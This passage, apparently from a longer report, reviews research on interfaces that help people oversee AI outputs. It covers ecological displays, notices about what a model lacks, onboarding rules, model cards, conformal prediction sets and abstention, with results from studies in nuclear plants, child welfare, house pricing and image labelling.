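Noticing a fault and finding its cause may call for different screens. In *Putting It All Together*, Burns (2000) tested three ecological displays on a simulated power station. The displays differed in whether related items appeared close together on the screen and close together in time. People detected faults fastest when related items were close in space but not in time. They diagnosed faults fastest and most accurately with the most integrated display, where items were close in both. Designers could therefore give overseers a simple overview for noticing problems and a linked view for investigating them.

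Bijsterbosch summarises a similar result from Ham and colleagues, who compared three displays of a nuclear plant's cooling system. Operators did significantly better with the display that made the links between processes and physical laws explicit. *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design*, which reports a study with DURESS, also concludes that a display based on the abstraction hierarchy can support reasoning better than one that shows only physical variables.

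St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013), in *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, gradually added noise to some of the sensors in a later version of DURESS. At every level of noise, people with the ecological display reached their targets significantly faster than people with the other display, and the system swung back and forth less around those targets. This is good evidence that ecological displays remain usable when sensors are noisy. But the study measured how well people controlled the process, not whether they noticed a bad sensor. Noise also makes a reading jitter, which shows that something is wrong, whereas a reading with a steady error, like the position lag in Delft, may look normal.

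### Trials with nuclear operators

Most of these studies used students or small simulations. In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) tested EID with six licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear plant like their own. The researchers compared ecological displays with a computerised version of the plant's original wall panels and with an improved version of those panels. The ecological displays covered only the turbine side of the plant, so the results concern the turbine operators.

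Each crew worked through six scenarios. The plant's procedures could resolve the problems in three of them, but not the unfamiliar problems in the other three. An expert awarded points for actions that other experts had specified in advance, and the researchers adjusted the scores for workload.

The ecological displays had a marked advantage only in unfamiliar scenarios and only in the first five to ten minutes, when operators were monitoring the plant before the first alarm. This pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.02) and accounted for 12% of the variation in scores. The researchers had also expected an advantage while operators dealt with the unfamiliar problems, but found hardly any difference then. Averaged over all conditions, the type of display had no significant effect.

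The period before the alarm is the most relevant to overseers of AI, because it resembles working with a gap that no detector has flagged. The result needs replication, though, because each crew used each display in only one scenario of each type, so the main finding is based on six turbine operators.

In the same research programme, *Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Kwok, 2007) measured the situation awareness of six crews with a self-rating and two sets of questions. Operators who were new to the ecological displays had awareness comparable to that of operators using traditional ones. Another analysis found better awareness with the ecological displays in scenarios the plant's designers had not planned for, but not in those where procedures applied. Both findings can be true because an overall average can hide an advantage that occurs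 only in unusual events.

### What carries over to AI

An abstraction hierarchy describes the work domain, not the software. Many AI systems work in domains that have laws an overseer could use. In blood, for example, acidity (pH), bicarbonate and the pressure of carbon dioxide obey a standard formula:

pH = 6.1 + log₁₀(bicarbonate / (0.03 × carbon dioxide pressure))

With a bicarbonate of 24 and a carbon dioxide pressure of 40, the pH should be 7.40. If a record shows 7.10 for the same sample, at least one of the three values is wrong. But blood gas machines usually calculate the bicarbonate from the other two values. When they do, the three values always fit the formula, so comparing them can't expose an error, as with the balance of the tank without an outflow meter. A useful check would need a separate laboratory measurement of bicarbonate.

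Usually no such formula connects a learned model's inputs to its output. If a model rates a patient's risk at 12%, that figure can't be derived from the inputs by any law of medicine. Running the model again would show only that it gives the same answer. An ecological display can therefore help an overseer check the model's inputs, but it is much less able to show that the conclusion is wrong.

Incomplete information can also be perfectly consistent. For the agent that added up half a sales table, only an independent count of the rows would have exposed the gap. How much EID can offer depends on whether the task provides checks of this kind:

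| Task | A relation that an overseer can check | What can still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up sales | Rows received equal rows in the table | Sales that nobody entered |
| Interpreting blood tests | Separately measured values fit the chemical formula | A test that nobody ordered |
| Reporting on an X-ray | Patient number and date match the request | A fracture that the model overlooked |
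| Summarising a set of documents | Every document on the list arrived | A relevant document missing from the list |

The relations for X-rays and documents are simple bookkeeping, so they can reveal a missing file but give little evidence of whether the report or summary is right.

Means-ends links are also harder to draw for a learned model. An engineer knows which pump fills the tank, but nobody can inspect a large network and tell which input led to a particular conclusion. The nearest substitutes are records of the data the model received and tests that remove an input to see whether the conclusion changes, with the limits already described.

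### Two proposals from 2026

Simões-Marques (2026), in *From Task to Intentionality Automation*, proposes ecological interface design (EID) for AI agents. The overseer would see a live map of the agent's work instead of a progress bar. The map would have four levels: the user's intent, the agent's plan, the tools it uses, and the data and code involved. The agent would present its sub-goals for approval before acting on them, and the screen would show the agent's uncertainty and the options it did not pursue.

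Such a map could help people notice when an agent has misunderstood its task. But its levels describe the agent's activity more than the domain it works in, which makes mismatches harder to find. For the failed search for vice presidents, the map would show an intent to count them, a plan to search by seniority, a people-search tool, and a search that returned zero results. These would all be consistent with each other, so the display would need a fact from outside the agent's account to expose the error, such as the service's list of accepted terms.

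AI4REALNET, a European project on electricity grids, railways and air traffic, has produced a different proposal. *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans* (Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing one large, opaque system with many small AI agents, called primitives, that people can understand. People would set the strategy and priorities and decide when to use each agent. A suitable agent has a clear purpose, a process people can follow and a manageable scope. To find candidates, the researchers break a job into tasks and subtasks, then work upwards from the smallest until they reach ones that score well on all three criteria.

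For railway disruptions, a suitable task for one agent would be "identify trains affected by the disruption at location X during time window Y", because it has specific inputs and an understandable rule. "Select the best rerouting strategy" would be too broad. Defining tasks this narrowly would make means-ends links easier to draw, although it relies on analysing people's tasks, whereas ecological interface design (EID) analyses the constraints of the railway. If part of the timetable failed to load, the agent could follow its rule perfectly and still list too few trains. The screen could connect the missing data to that list, and then to any decision based on it.

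Neither proposal includes a test on overseers. Simões-Marques offers a conceptual argument, and Dettling and colleagues state that they have not yet built or evaluated their system. They plan to measure the system's performance and whether people accept it, but neither measure would show whether overseers catch more errors.

### A display for a hospital warning system

The patient rated as low risk on the basis of an assumed normal lactate can serve as an example. Suppose the patient's bicarbonate, which did arrive, is low at 15. Since lactic acid uses up bicarbonate, this fits badly with a normal lactate. An ecological display could connect these facts as follows:

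| Level | What the screen shows | Link to the level below |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose: detect deterioration | Risk: low. Would be high if lactate is raised. | Depends on acid balance |
| Abstract function: acid balance | Low bicarbonate does not fit the assumed normal lactate. | Depends on circulation, breathing and kidney function |
| Generalised function: bodily processes | Breathing and kidneys: normal. Circulation: cannot fully assess. | Circulation depends on blood pressure and lactate |
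| Physical function: tests and monitors | Blood pressure: measured. Lactate: assumed, no result. | Lactate depends on the 06:10 blood sample |
| Physical form: samples and equipment | Sample reached the analyser. Result did not reach the record. | End of the chain |

Clicking "low" would highlight the path from the rating down to the lost result, and pointing at the lactate entry would highlight everything that depends on it. The normal screen would show only the top line and a warning that two values don't fit, because a simple view may be better for noticing a problem. The doctor could open the other levels to investigate. Separate buttons would let the doctor accept the rating, change it or get the lactate result first.

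The hospital's software should supply the entries about the sample, not the model, and doctors should specify the medical relations. The statement that the risk "would be high" can come from rerunning the model with a high lactate value. The rerun shows only how the model responds, so the doctor still has to judge whether the result makes sense for the patient.

The link between lactate and bicarbonate is weaker than the law for the water tank. Diarrhoea or diabetes, for example, can also lower bicarbonate, so a mismatch is a reason to look for the missing lactate result, not proof that it would be high. Some patients with high lactate have normal bicarbonate, and for them the display would show that the lactate result is missing but would not show a contradiction.

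Staff would need training to use the links well. The nuclear crews had about seven hours of training, and the Delft participants had ten practice runs with a diagram they already knew. A hospital that can't spare that much time might do better to show only the top line. A fair trial would compare the linked display with a plain list of the same facts, to find out whether the links help doctors or whether telling them that the lactate is missing is enough.

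## Telling overseers what a model always lacks and where it fails

A system's blind spots and usual weaknesses stay the same from case to case, so designers can explain them in overseers' training or show the same notice beside every output.

Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had little information of this kind. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a call screener recommends whether the county should investigate, and a supervisor decides. Since 2016, a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has scored each report from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will later enter foster care. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the score condenses hundreds of items from administrative records, such as criminal history and earlier contact with child welfare. The screener can see these records and also hears what the caller reports.

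*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) draws on observations and interviews with nine screeners and four supervisors. Most knew very little about what data the tool used, even after years of working with it, and one screener asked the interviewer what the data was. The county publishes documentation about the tool, but its administrators told workers little because they feared that workers would alter entries to get the score they wanted.

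Workers instead experimented by betting on what a score would be, or by running the tool with and without a particular family member. They also recognised some blind spots from what they knew about a case. One score seemed high mainly because the records included the child's father, but the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another case the score was low, but workers recommended an investigation because the caller had made worrying claims about a visiting relative who was not in the tool's records. An earlier analysis of the hotline's decisions found that workers could often detect and override wrong scores, so people can compensate for blind spots without a notice. But these workers' knowledge of the tool was patchy, and its scores still often surprised them.

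Since 2018 the tool has used a broad category for each allegation, such as "Neglect" or "Parent/Child Conflict", but none of the details. An accurate notice would therefore tell overseers that the score uses only the category of the allegation, not that it leaves out the allegation entirely. This notice would probably not help anyone manipulate the score, because it doesn't reveal which entries raise it.

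### An experiment with three hidden features

In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) tested whether such notices help. They asked 664 people in the United States to predict the sale prices of 24 houses. For each house, participants saw eight features and a model's prediction. The model used five of the features but lacked the rating of the house's materials and finish, the number of full bathrooms and the type of heating.

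Participants learned the true price after each of the first 12 houses, which served as training. They got no feedback on the other 12, which the researchers used to measure accuracy. The model's accuracy was 69.8% without the hidden features and 80.6% with them. Adding these features would have raised the model's prediction for half the houses and lowered it for the other half, so nobody could do well just by always guessing higher than the model.

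The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group got no prompts. Another got a single prompt before training, which named the three features that the model lacked. The last group got this initial prompt and also saw the three features highlighted in yellow beside every house, with a suggestion to take them into consideration. All three groups beat the model:

| Group | How much closer people came to the true price than the model did, on average |
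|---|---|
| No prompts | $17,466 |
| Initial prompt | $15,560 |
| Initial and continuous prompts | $20,226 |

Neither kind of prompt significantly improved accuracy over no prompts, so the $2,760 advantage of continuous prompts may be due to chance. Among the 492 people with less experience browsing homes for sale, the initial prompt significantly increased error, but this result is borderline because the estimated effect is only about 1.9 times its standard error. Each person made 12 predictions, and one person's errors tend to be alike. The analysis allowed for differences between houses but not between people, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

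Prompts did change how people reached their predictions. The researchers tried to explain each prediction from the model's estimate and the three hidden features. With continuous prompts, the part they couldn't explain fell by almost half. The drop came entirely from the 172 people with more experience, who seem to have relied more on their own reading of all the features when they didn't have continuous prompts. One experienced participant, who had seen only the initial prompt, wrote that the model's predictions didn't help, "especially since they were missing information". That person had rejected a useful estimate because it was incomplete, a risk Holstein and colleagues call "overshooting". They suggest that continuous prompts reduced this risk by showing people exactly which features to be sceptical about.

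### Why the prompts may have made so little difference

Holstein and colleagues offer two main reasons. There were only eight features, so people could easily look at all of them, and feedback during training helped them discover which ones the model handled badly. Across the three groups, 80% of participants wrote that they had used at least one hidden feature. The group without prompts had therefore already learned much of what the prompts were meant to teach.

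Prompts might help more in call screening than in the experiment, because a screener has hundreds of items to consider and seldom gets immediate feedback. The experiment also displayed the value of every hidden feature, whereas a hospital nurse may have to remember to ask whether a patient lives alone, and people often overlook what a screen doesn't mention. Both arguments are plausible, but this experiment can't confirm them.

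Accuracy may also be too narrow a test. A predicted house price can be checked against the sale price, but *Training Towards Critical Use* (2023) points out that in fields such as social work and healthcare, there may be no single correct answer that matches both what the AI predicts and what the decision-maker is trying to achieve. The Allegheny score predicts foster care placement, whereas screeners also have to judge whether a child is safe now. A notice could explain this difference as another lasting limit of the score.

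### Having the missing fact is not the same as using it well

Holstein and colleagues gave everyone the same facts and varied the notice, whereas Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues varied the facts instead of the notice in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (2025). Their model predicted the prices of 15 Californian houses from the address, the floor area and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Of 101 participants, 48 also saw a photograph of each house and 53 did not. Participants made their own prediction first, then saw the model's and gave a final answer.

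| | Average error alone | Average error with the model |
|---|---|---|
| People without photographs | $251,282 | $160,095 |
| People with photographs | $200,510 | $148,009 |

The model's average error was $163,080. Only the people with photographs beat it by a statistically significant margin, so information the model lacks can be worth having. But the experiment can't show whether a notice helps, because the researchers stressed to participants that the model had no access to the images, as an earlier report on the experiment explains (*On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams*, Hemmer, Vössing and colleagues, 2022).

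Even with both the photograph and this explanation, people missed much of the possible gain. If they had always chosen the better of their own prediction and the model's, they would have reduced the model's average error by $61,970. They achieved $27,860 of that, or 45%, but lost $12,789 by making other predictions worse. The net gain was $15,071. They knew that the model had never seen the house, but evidently they still couldn't always tell when to trust their own impression of it.

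The possible gain also depends on how much the person's information overlaps with the model's. *Judgmental Versus Statistical Prediction* (1993) proposed that the relative accuracy of people and models depends on how much contextual information is available and who has it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which more overlap narrows the range of AI ability where the two together beat either alone. If the overlap is large, a weak AI can do more harm through misuse than good, and a strong AI does better without the person. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) finds that if a person's errors and the AI's are negatively correlated, the person can combine both judgments in a way that guarantees an improvement on average, even when unsure who has the better information. These are theoretical results,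 and real overseers may not find the right way to combine the judgments.

### Which way to adjust, and by how much

A notice that a fact is missing leaves the overseer with two further questions: whether the fact should raise or lower the estimate, and by how much. A simple case shows what the answers depend on. Suppose a house's price y depends on visible features x and a hidden feature z:

y = a + c·x + b·z

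Like the heart-attack model that lacked a trait, a well-made model that sees only x averages over the hidden feature:

ŷ = a + c·x + b·E[z|x]

E[z|x] is the average value of the hidden feature among houses with the same visible features. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the right correction:

y − ŷ = b · (z − E[z|x])

Suppose each point on the finish rating adds $25,000 to a house's price. The average rating is 5 for the whole town but 7 for houses built around 2004. Because the model has the year of construction, its estimate for a 2004 house in effect already includes a rating of 7. If the house is rated 8, the overseer should add $25,000. Someone who compared the rating with the town average would add $75,000. For a similar house rated 6, that person would add $25,000 when the right correction is to subtract $25,000.

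Holstein and colleagues call this mistake "double counting", because the year of construction already carries part of the information in the rating. Their third hidden feature, heating, posed the same risk because it predicted prices well on its own but raised the model's accuracy by only 0.8 points when added. Less experienced people who got prompts tried to use heating during training, then stopped. They had feedback, and 10 of the 12 training houses had the same heating, so they could easily see that it didn't help. An overseer without feedback might keep double counting indefinitely.

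One participant with continuous prompts came close to the right method without a formula, by assuming that the model took "an average stance" on the unknown features and moving the price up or down from there. Designers could teach this method in a one-sentence notice: "The estimate assumes a typical finish for a house of this age and size."

### Finding where a model fails and turning it into rules

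Developers may know that a model often makes mistakes without knowing which missing fact causes them. They can still look for types of cases in which it does badly and teach people to recognise them. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated this with a method called IntegrAI. Onboarding here means a short course that people take before they work with the AI. The method has five steps:

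1. People do the task alone and with the AI, so the researchers learn where people do better than the AI and when they already rely on it.
2. Software converts each case into an embedding, a list of numbers in which similar cases lie close together.
3. An algorithm searches for regions of similar cases where people would do better if they followed a single instruction, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI".
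4. A language model describes each region in words.
5. People practise on an example from each region, get feedback, and then see the description, the instruction and more examples.

A region is a set of cases around a central point c. A case with embedding e belongs to it if

‖w ∘ (e − c)‖ < γ

Here γ is the radius, and the weights w determine how much each number in the list counts. The full method also includes the AI's answer in the list. The algorithm looks for regions where a rule would improve on what people already do. If people get 70 of 100 cases in a region right by habit and would get 85 right by using the AI, the rule adds 15 correct answers. If they already use the AI there, the rule adds nothing and isn't worth teaching.

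Describing a region is hard because the description has to exclude other cases as well as fit the ones inside. For a set of images of empty highways at night, the language model's first description didn't mention that there were no cars. The software then searched for counterexamples, such as a busy city street at night that closely matched the description, and asked for a new one. After two rounds, the description referred to a "clear and uncongested highway during the night". People also find this difficult. In an earlier study by the same group, only half the participants described the regions accurately, and that half performed significantly better than the rest.

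Mozannar and colleagues tested the course on two tasks. In one, people decided whether a blurred road image contained a traffic light, with help from an image detector. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions with help from the language model GPT-3.5. Everyone first saw a card that described the AI's inputs, its training data, and its accuracy on average and on several types of cases. Some people also got case-by-case recommendations to use or ignore the AI.

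| | Accuracy on traffic lights | Accuracy on questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, card only | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Card and onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Card and recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Card, onboarding and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Onboarding raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points over the card alone, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). It is less clear that the rules caused the improvement. Another group practised with feedback on regions from a different algorithm, without descriptions or instructions, and reached 80.4%. That is 2.2 points below the full course, and the difference could easily be chance because each figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Practice and feedback may explain some of the benefit, as they probably did in the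 house-price experiment.

Onboarding had no benefit on the questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons. The AI, GPT-3.5, was 20 points more accurate than people working alone, which left them little to correct. It also gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer and sometimes wrote that the question didn't contain enough information, so people already had a useful warning. Recommendations without onboarding lowered accuracy by about 5 points, although the evidence is weak (p = 0.10).

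The regions the algorithm found also only weakly matched the true ones. In simulations of an AI and a person with known strengths and weaknesses, the match scored between 0.02 and 0.17, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A rule can improve average accuracy without showing accurately where the model fails, so overseers shouldn't read it as a complete list of the model's weaknesses. Developers would also have to repeat the search when they replace the model, because results for GPT-3.5 don't show where a current language model makes mistakes.

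The card's accuracy figures are also hard to apply. They were 62% for images with one to four traffic lights and 86% for images with none, but an overseer is trying to find out whether there is a light in the first place. The figures do show that the detector missed lights in 38% of the images that had a few, and reported a light in only 14% of the images that had none. The card would have been more useful with a plain warning: "This detector misses lights more often than it reports lights that aren't there, so a result of 'no lights' needs a second look."

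### Model cards for AI teammates

A model card is a document that describes how a model works and its strengths and weaknesses. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared reading a card about an agent with practising with the agent. In a simulated reconnaissance mission, 60 people each flew one aircraft while a rule-based agent flew another. The team had to identify targets and, at greater risk, the targets' weapons. Twenty people read a six-page card about the agent, 20 practised with it for one round, and 20 had only basic instructions on how to command it. Everyone then played four scored rounds.

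| Group | Average score per round | Correct answers on a three-question quiz about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 1,275 | 1.50 |
| Model card | 1,287 | 1.85 |
| Practice round | 1,295 | 1.84 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and situation awareness was similar across the groups. With 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

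The card did affect strategy. It explained that weapons did less damage to the agent's aircraft than to the person's, and its readers quickly sent the agent after the weapons. Many of them left all the risk to the agent, which usually gave them a safe score of around 1,300 but ruled out the highest scores. People who had practised were more willing to let the agent choose its own priorities, because they had watched it do so with nothing at stake. Some card readers avoided that mode because they didn't understand it and didn't want to experiment during a scored round.

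In interviews, people valued knowing how the agent chose its targets and where it was stronger or weaker than they were. Most found the card's formulas too complicated to use during play, and eight of its readers needed a round or two before they could apply the information. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a card with structured training and free experimentation. This seems sensible for coordination, but the study didn't plant errors in the agent's work, so it doesn't show whether a card helps people catch such errors.

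Cards can also affect whether people use an AI at all. Erlei and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which some AI systems were of low quality, and varied how much buyers were told about the systems. Missing information discouraged buyers from using AI, but even partial disclosure could make their decisions more efficient. These buyers chose whether to rely on a system, whereas an overseer usually judges the outputs of a system that someone else has chosen.

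### Writing a notice that people can use

These notices gave people different kinds of help:

| Notice | Names a missing fact? | Gives a direction? | Gives an amount? | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts about hidden features (Holstein and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | No significant improvement |
| Explanation that the model never saw the photographs (Hemmer and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | Not tested separately |
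| Onboarding rules (Mozannar and colleagues) | No | Use or ignore the AI | Accuracy of people and AI in each region | Better on traffic lights, no benefit on questions |
| Model card for an agent (Bowers and colleagues) | No, describes strengths and weaknesses | Suggests who should do which task | No | No significant difference in scores |

The only notice with a significant benefit included an instruction. This is only weak evidence that direction matters, because the tasks differed and the onboarding also included practice. A useful next test would compare the same notice with and without a direction or an amount, which none of the experiments did.

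Developers can often work out both by collecting the missing fact for a sample of past cases. Suppose a readmission model has no data on whether patients live alone, and a hospital asks 2,000 patients with a predicted risk of about 12% whether they do. Of the 500 who live alone, 90 (18%) are readmitted, compared with 150 (10%) of the other 1,500. The notice could then read: "This model has no data on whether the patient lives alone. For a patient with a predicted risk of 12%, the actual risk is about 18% if they live alone and 10% if they do not."

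Comparing patients with the same predicted risk avoids double counting. People who live alone may also be older, for example, and the model already accounts for age. Comparing everyone who lives alone with everyone who doesn't would count the effect of age again. The sample also has to be large. With 500 patients living alone, the margin of error on the 18% is about 3 points either way, and with 50 it would be about 11. The hospital should repeat the comparison at other levels of predicted risk, since the correction may be different for a patient at 40%.

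*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) describes a related measure of how much one party's information could add to another's decisions. Across four tasks in an existing dataset, the measure predicted how much an AI's advice improved people's accuracy. Developers could apply the same idea in reverse to check whether overseers know enough beyond the model's inputs to make a notice worth their attention.

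Once a hospital has this data, it may do better to add the fact to the model. A notice is still useful while staff build the new version, or if nobody can reliably record the fact for every patient. Some facts are hard to record even for a sample, such as a caller's tone of voice or a patient's distress. Holstein and colleagues warn that developers can't use data to check whether the model already accounts for these facts indirectly. They also warn that people may judge them less accurately across cultural differences, so a prompt to consider them could strengthen existing biases. For such facts, the notice can name what the model lacks and explain that its estimate assumes a typical case, but it shouldn't suggest an amount that nobody has measured.

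## Case-by-case warnings, confidence levels and abstention

A standing notice is the same for every case, so overseers must judge for themselves when it matters. An online experiment in *Warnings and Endorsements* suggests that they do this badly. Participants adjusted an AI's predictions for a mix of ordinary cases and outliers, which differ greatly from the rest. They should have adjusted the outliers more, but they treated the two kinds too similarly. Their final predictions were about 2.4 to 2.8 times as far from the best possible ones as those of people who saw only one kind.

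A signal that changes with the case could show overseers where to look harder. There are four main forms:

| Signal | What an overseer might see beside a brain scan | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of an unusual input | "This scan differs from the training data." | Whether the model's answer is wrong |
| Confidence level | "Bleeding: 70% confident." | Which evidence is weak or absent |
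| Prediction set | "Bleeding, tumour or calcification." | Which of these answers is right |
| Abstention | "No answer. Please read this scan yourself." | Why the model gave no answer |

A warning usually comes from an out-of-distribution score that has crossed a threshold, and a confidence level usually comes from the model's own probabilities. To make a model abstain, developers choose a range of scores in which it tends to be wrong, and the software withholds any answer whose score falls in that range. Researchers call this selective prediction or deferral.

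### How conformal prediction builds a set of answers

Conformal prediction is a method for building prediction sets that contain the right answer a chosen share of the time, such as 95%. Developers need a calibration set, which consists of cases with known answers that they kept out of training. In its simplest form, the method has three steps:

1. Run the model on 99 calibration cases and note the probability it gave to the right answer in each.
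2. Find the fifth-lowest of these probabilities. Suppose it is 0.08.
3. For a new case, list every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.08.

If the model assigns a new scan a probability of 0.70 for bleeding, 0.15 for tumour, 0.10 for calcification and 0.05 for everything else, the set contains the first three answers. If it assigns 0.97 to bleeding on a clearer scan, the set contains only bleeding. The set is therefore larger when the model is less certain.

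The guarantee comes from a simple argument about ranks. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, the probability of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all of them are put in order. It falls below the fifth-lowest calibration value only if it takes one of the bottom five places, which happens 5% of the time. So the set C(X) for an input X contains the right answer Y at least 95% of the time:

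P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α, where α = 0.05

This guarantee holds for any model, though a bad model will produce large sets. But it applies only to the average over all cases. If five scans in six are easy and their sets contain the right answer 99% of the time, the average will be 95% even if the sets for the hard sixth contain it only 75% of the time.

Distribution shift breaks the argument because the new case is no longer equally likely to take any rank. Suppose the hospital starts scanning small children, and the model gives the right answer a probability below 0.08 in 30% of their scans. The children's sets will then contain the right answer only 70% of the time, though they are still labeled 95%. The sets may grow as the model becomes less certain, which can make up for part of the loss, but this isn't guaranteed. A set also can't include a diagnosis that the model has no category for, and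 patients with identical records get the same set even if a hidden trait separates them.

### How people handle unfamiliar cases without a signal

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, studied how people work with an AI on familiar and out-of-distribution cases. They varied the cases and the explanations, but did not warn participants when a case was unfamiliar to the model.

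There were three tasks, with 1,296 people in each. In two of them, people predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release or reoffend within two years. The models had learned only from defendants aged about 25 or over, so younger defendants were OOD. In the remaining task, people guessed someone's profession from an online biography, and short biographies were OOD. Each person judged ten familiar and ten OOD cases. One group in each task worked without any AI:

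| Task | People alone, familiar | AI alone, familiar | People alone, OOD | AI alone, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

People with the AI's help did worse than the AI alone on familiar cases in all three tasks. The gap was smaller on out-of-distribution cases, but even there people never beat the AI by a statistically significant margin.

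In the pretrial task, people agreed with the AI about 10 percentage points less often on out-of-distribution (OOD) cases, and they also agreed less with its wrong predictions. The same drop appeared among people who never saw the AI's predictions, so it is weak evidence that people noticed when the model was unreliable. People and the model may instead judge young defendants differently. For biographies, agreement was no lower on OOD cases than on familiar ones. These results give little reason to expect overseers to spot unfamiliar inputs unaided, and they don't show whether a warning would help.

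### Pointing out what is unusual

An experiment in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) did test a warning. The 800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used only two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Two of the apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model predicted a price of $1,516,000 for one of them, which had 726 square feet. With one bathroom, the prediction would have been $816,000. The model's formula did not include the number of bedrooms, so it could not account for how odd three bathrooms were in a one-bedroom apartment. The screen listed the number of bedrooms, so people could notice this.

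Half the participants saw a red message above these two apartments about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take it into account. For each apartment, their estimates were roughly a third of a standard deviation further from the model's inflated prediction than those of participants without the message (p < 0.001 for both).

People who could see the model's formula corrected its prediction less than people who saw only the price, but this difference was not significant when both groups saw the message. The researchers suspect that the formula's details had distracted people from the apartment itself.

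The apartments were invented and had no true price, so the experiment can't show how accurate people's estimates were. An earlier experiment in the same paper included a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, but the model predicted $1.19 million. People who saw the prediction made worse estimates than people without a model, so in that case there was an error for a warning to correct.

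The researchers wrote the warning by hand and showed it only where it was needed, so no one saw a false warning. They also didn't test a vaguer one, such as "this apartment is unusual". The result is good evidence that a correct and specific warning can change what people do, but we can't tell from it how much of the effect came from naming the feature.

### Prediction sets for distorted photographs

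Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, recruited 600 people to label photographs with one of 1,000 categories. A quarter of them saw no predictions. The others saw the model's top prediction with its probability, its top ten with their probabilities, or a conformal prediction set designed for 95% coverage. Each person labelled 16 photographs. The researchers had made 12 of these out-of-distribution (OOD) by adding heavy blur, snow or frost.

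On distorted photographs that were still easy for the model, people labelled 79.5% correctly with a prediction set, 85.7% with the top ten predictions and 89.6% with just the top prediction. The right answer was on the screen every time, so the extra answers only gave people more to search through.

The sets did better on distorted photographs that the model found hard, but only for some of them:

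| What people saw | Accuracy where sets were smaller (30 answers on average) | Accuracy where sets were larger (91 answers on average) |
|---|---|---|
| No predictions | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| Top prediction | 16.9% | 40.9% |
| Top ten predictions | 36.3% | 30.1% |
| Prediction set | 45.1% | 51.1% |

Smaller sets raised accuracy by more than 21 points over no help, but people did equally well with or without the larger sets. The top prediction was almost always wrong for both kinds of photograph, and people who saw it did worse than people who had no help. Each column covers only ten photographs, so the difference between the columns may partly depend on which ones the researchers chose.

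The comparison also somewhat favored prediction sets. For the hard photographs in the table, 90% of the sets contained the right answer, while Zhang and colleagues found that coverage on distorted images was typically about 80%. A stronger shift could lower it further. Even with 90% coverage, people found the right answer only about half the time. A list of 91 answers nearly amounts to saying that the model doesn't know, and the researchers suggest that it might be better to withhold predictions in such cases.

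### Telling people that the model has abstained

Developers often estimate the benefit of abstention from old records. They combine the model's answers on the cases it handles with people's past answers on the rest. This assumes that people judge a case the same way after learning that a model declined it, but two experiments show that they don't.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. The model gave each photograph a score for how likely it was to contain an animal, and deferred when the score fell within a middle range. The 198 participants each judged 80 photographs, all of which the model had deferred on. The researchers varied whether the screen mentioned the deferral and whether it showed the model's prediction, which was wrong for half the photographs. Each person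 saw 20 photographs under each of the four combinations:

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% correct | about 56.5% correct |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% correct | about 59% correct |

(The figures for shown predictions follow from the averages in the paper.) Telling people that the system had deferred, without showing its prediction, raised accuracy by 3.5 points. The notice didn't indicate whether there was an animal, so people seem to have become better at telling whether one was present, not just more inclined to give one answer. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people inferred the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder. But everyone saw photographs with and without the notice, so they may have done this partly by concentrating less on the unmarked ones.

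Showing people the model's prediction did harm because the photographs the model got wrong were also hard for people. Most people would have agreed with its correct predictions anyway, but when it was wrong, they were close to guessing and easily misled. Their accuracy on those photographs fell to 41.9% if they saw the prediction without the deferral notice, compared with 50.6% in the other conditions.

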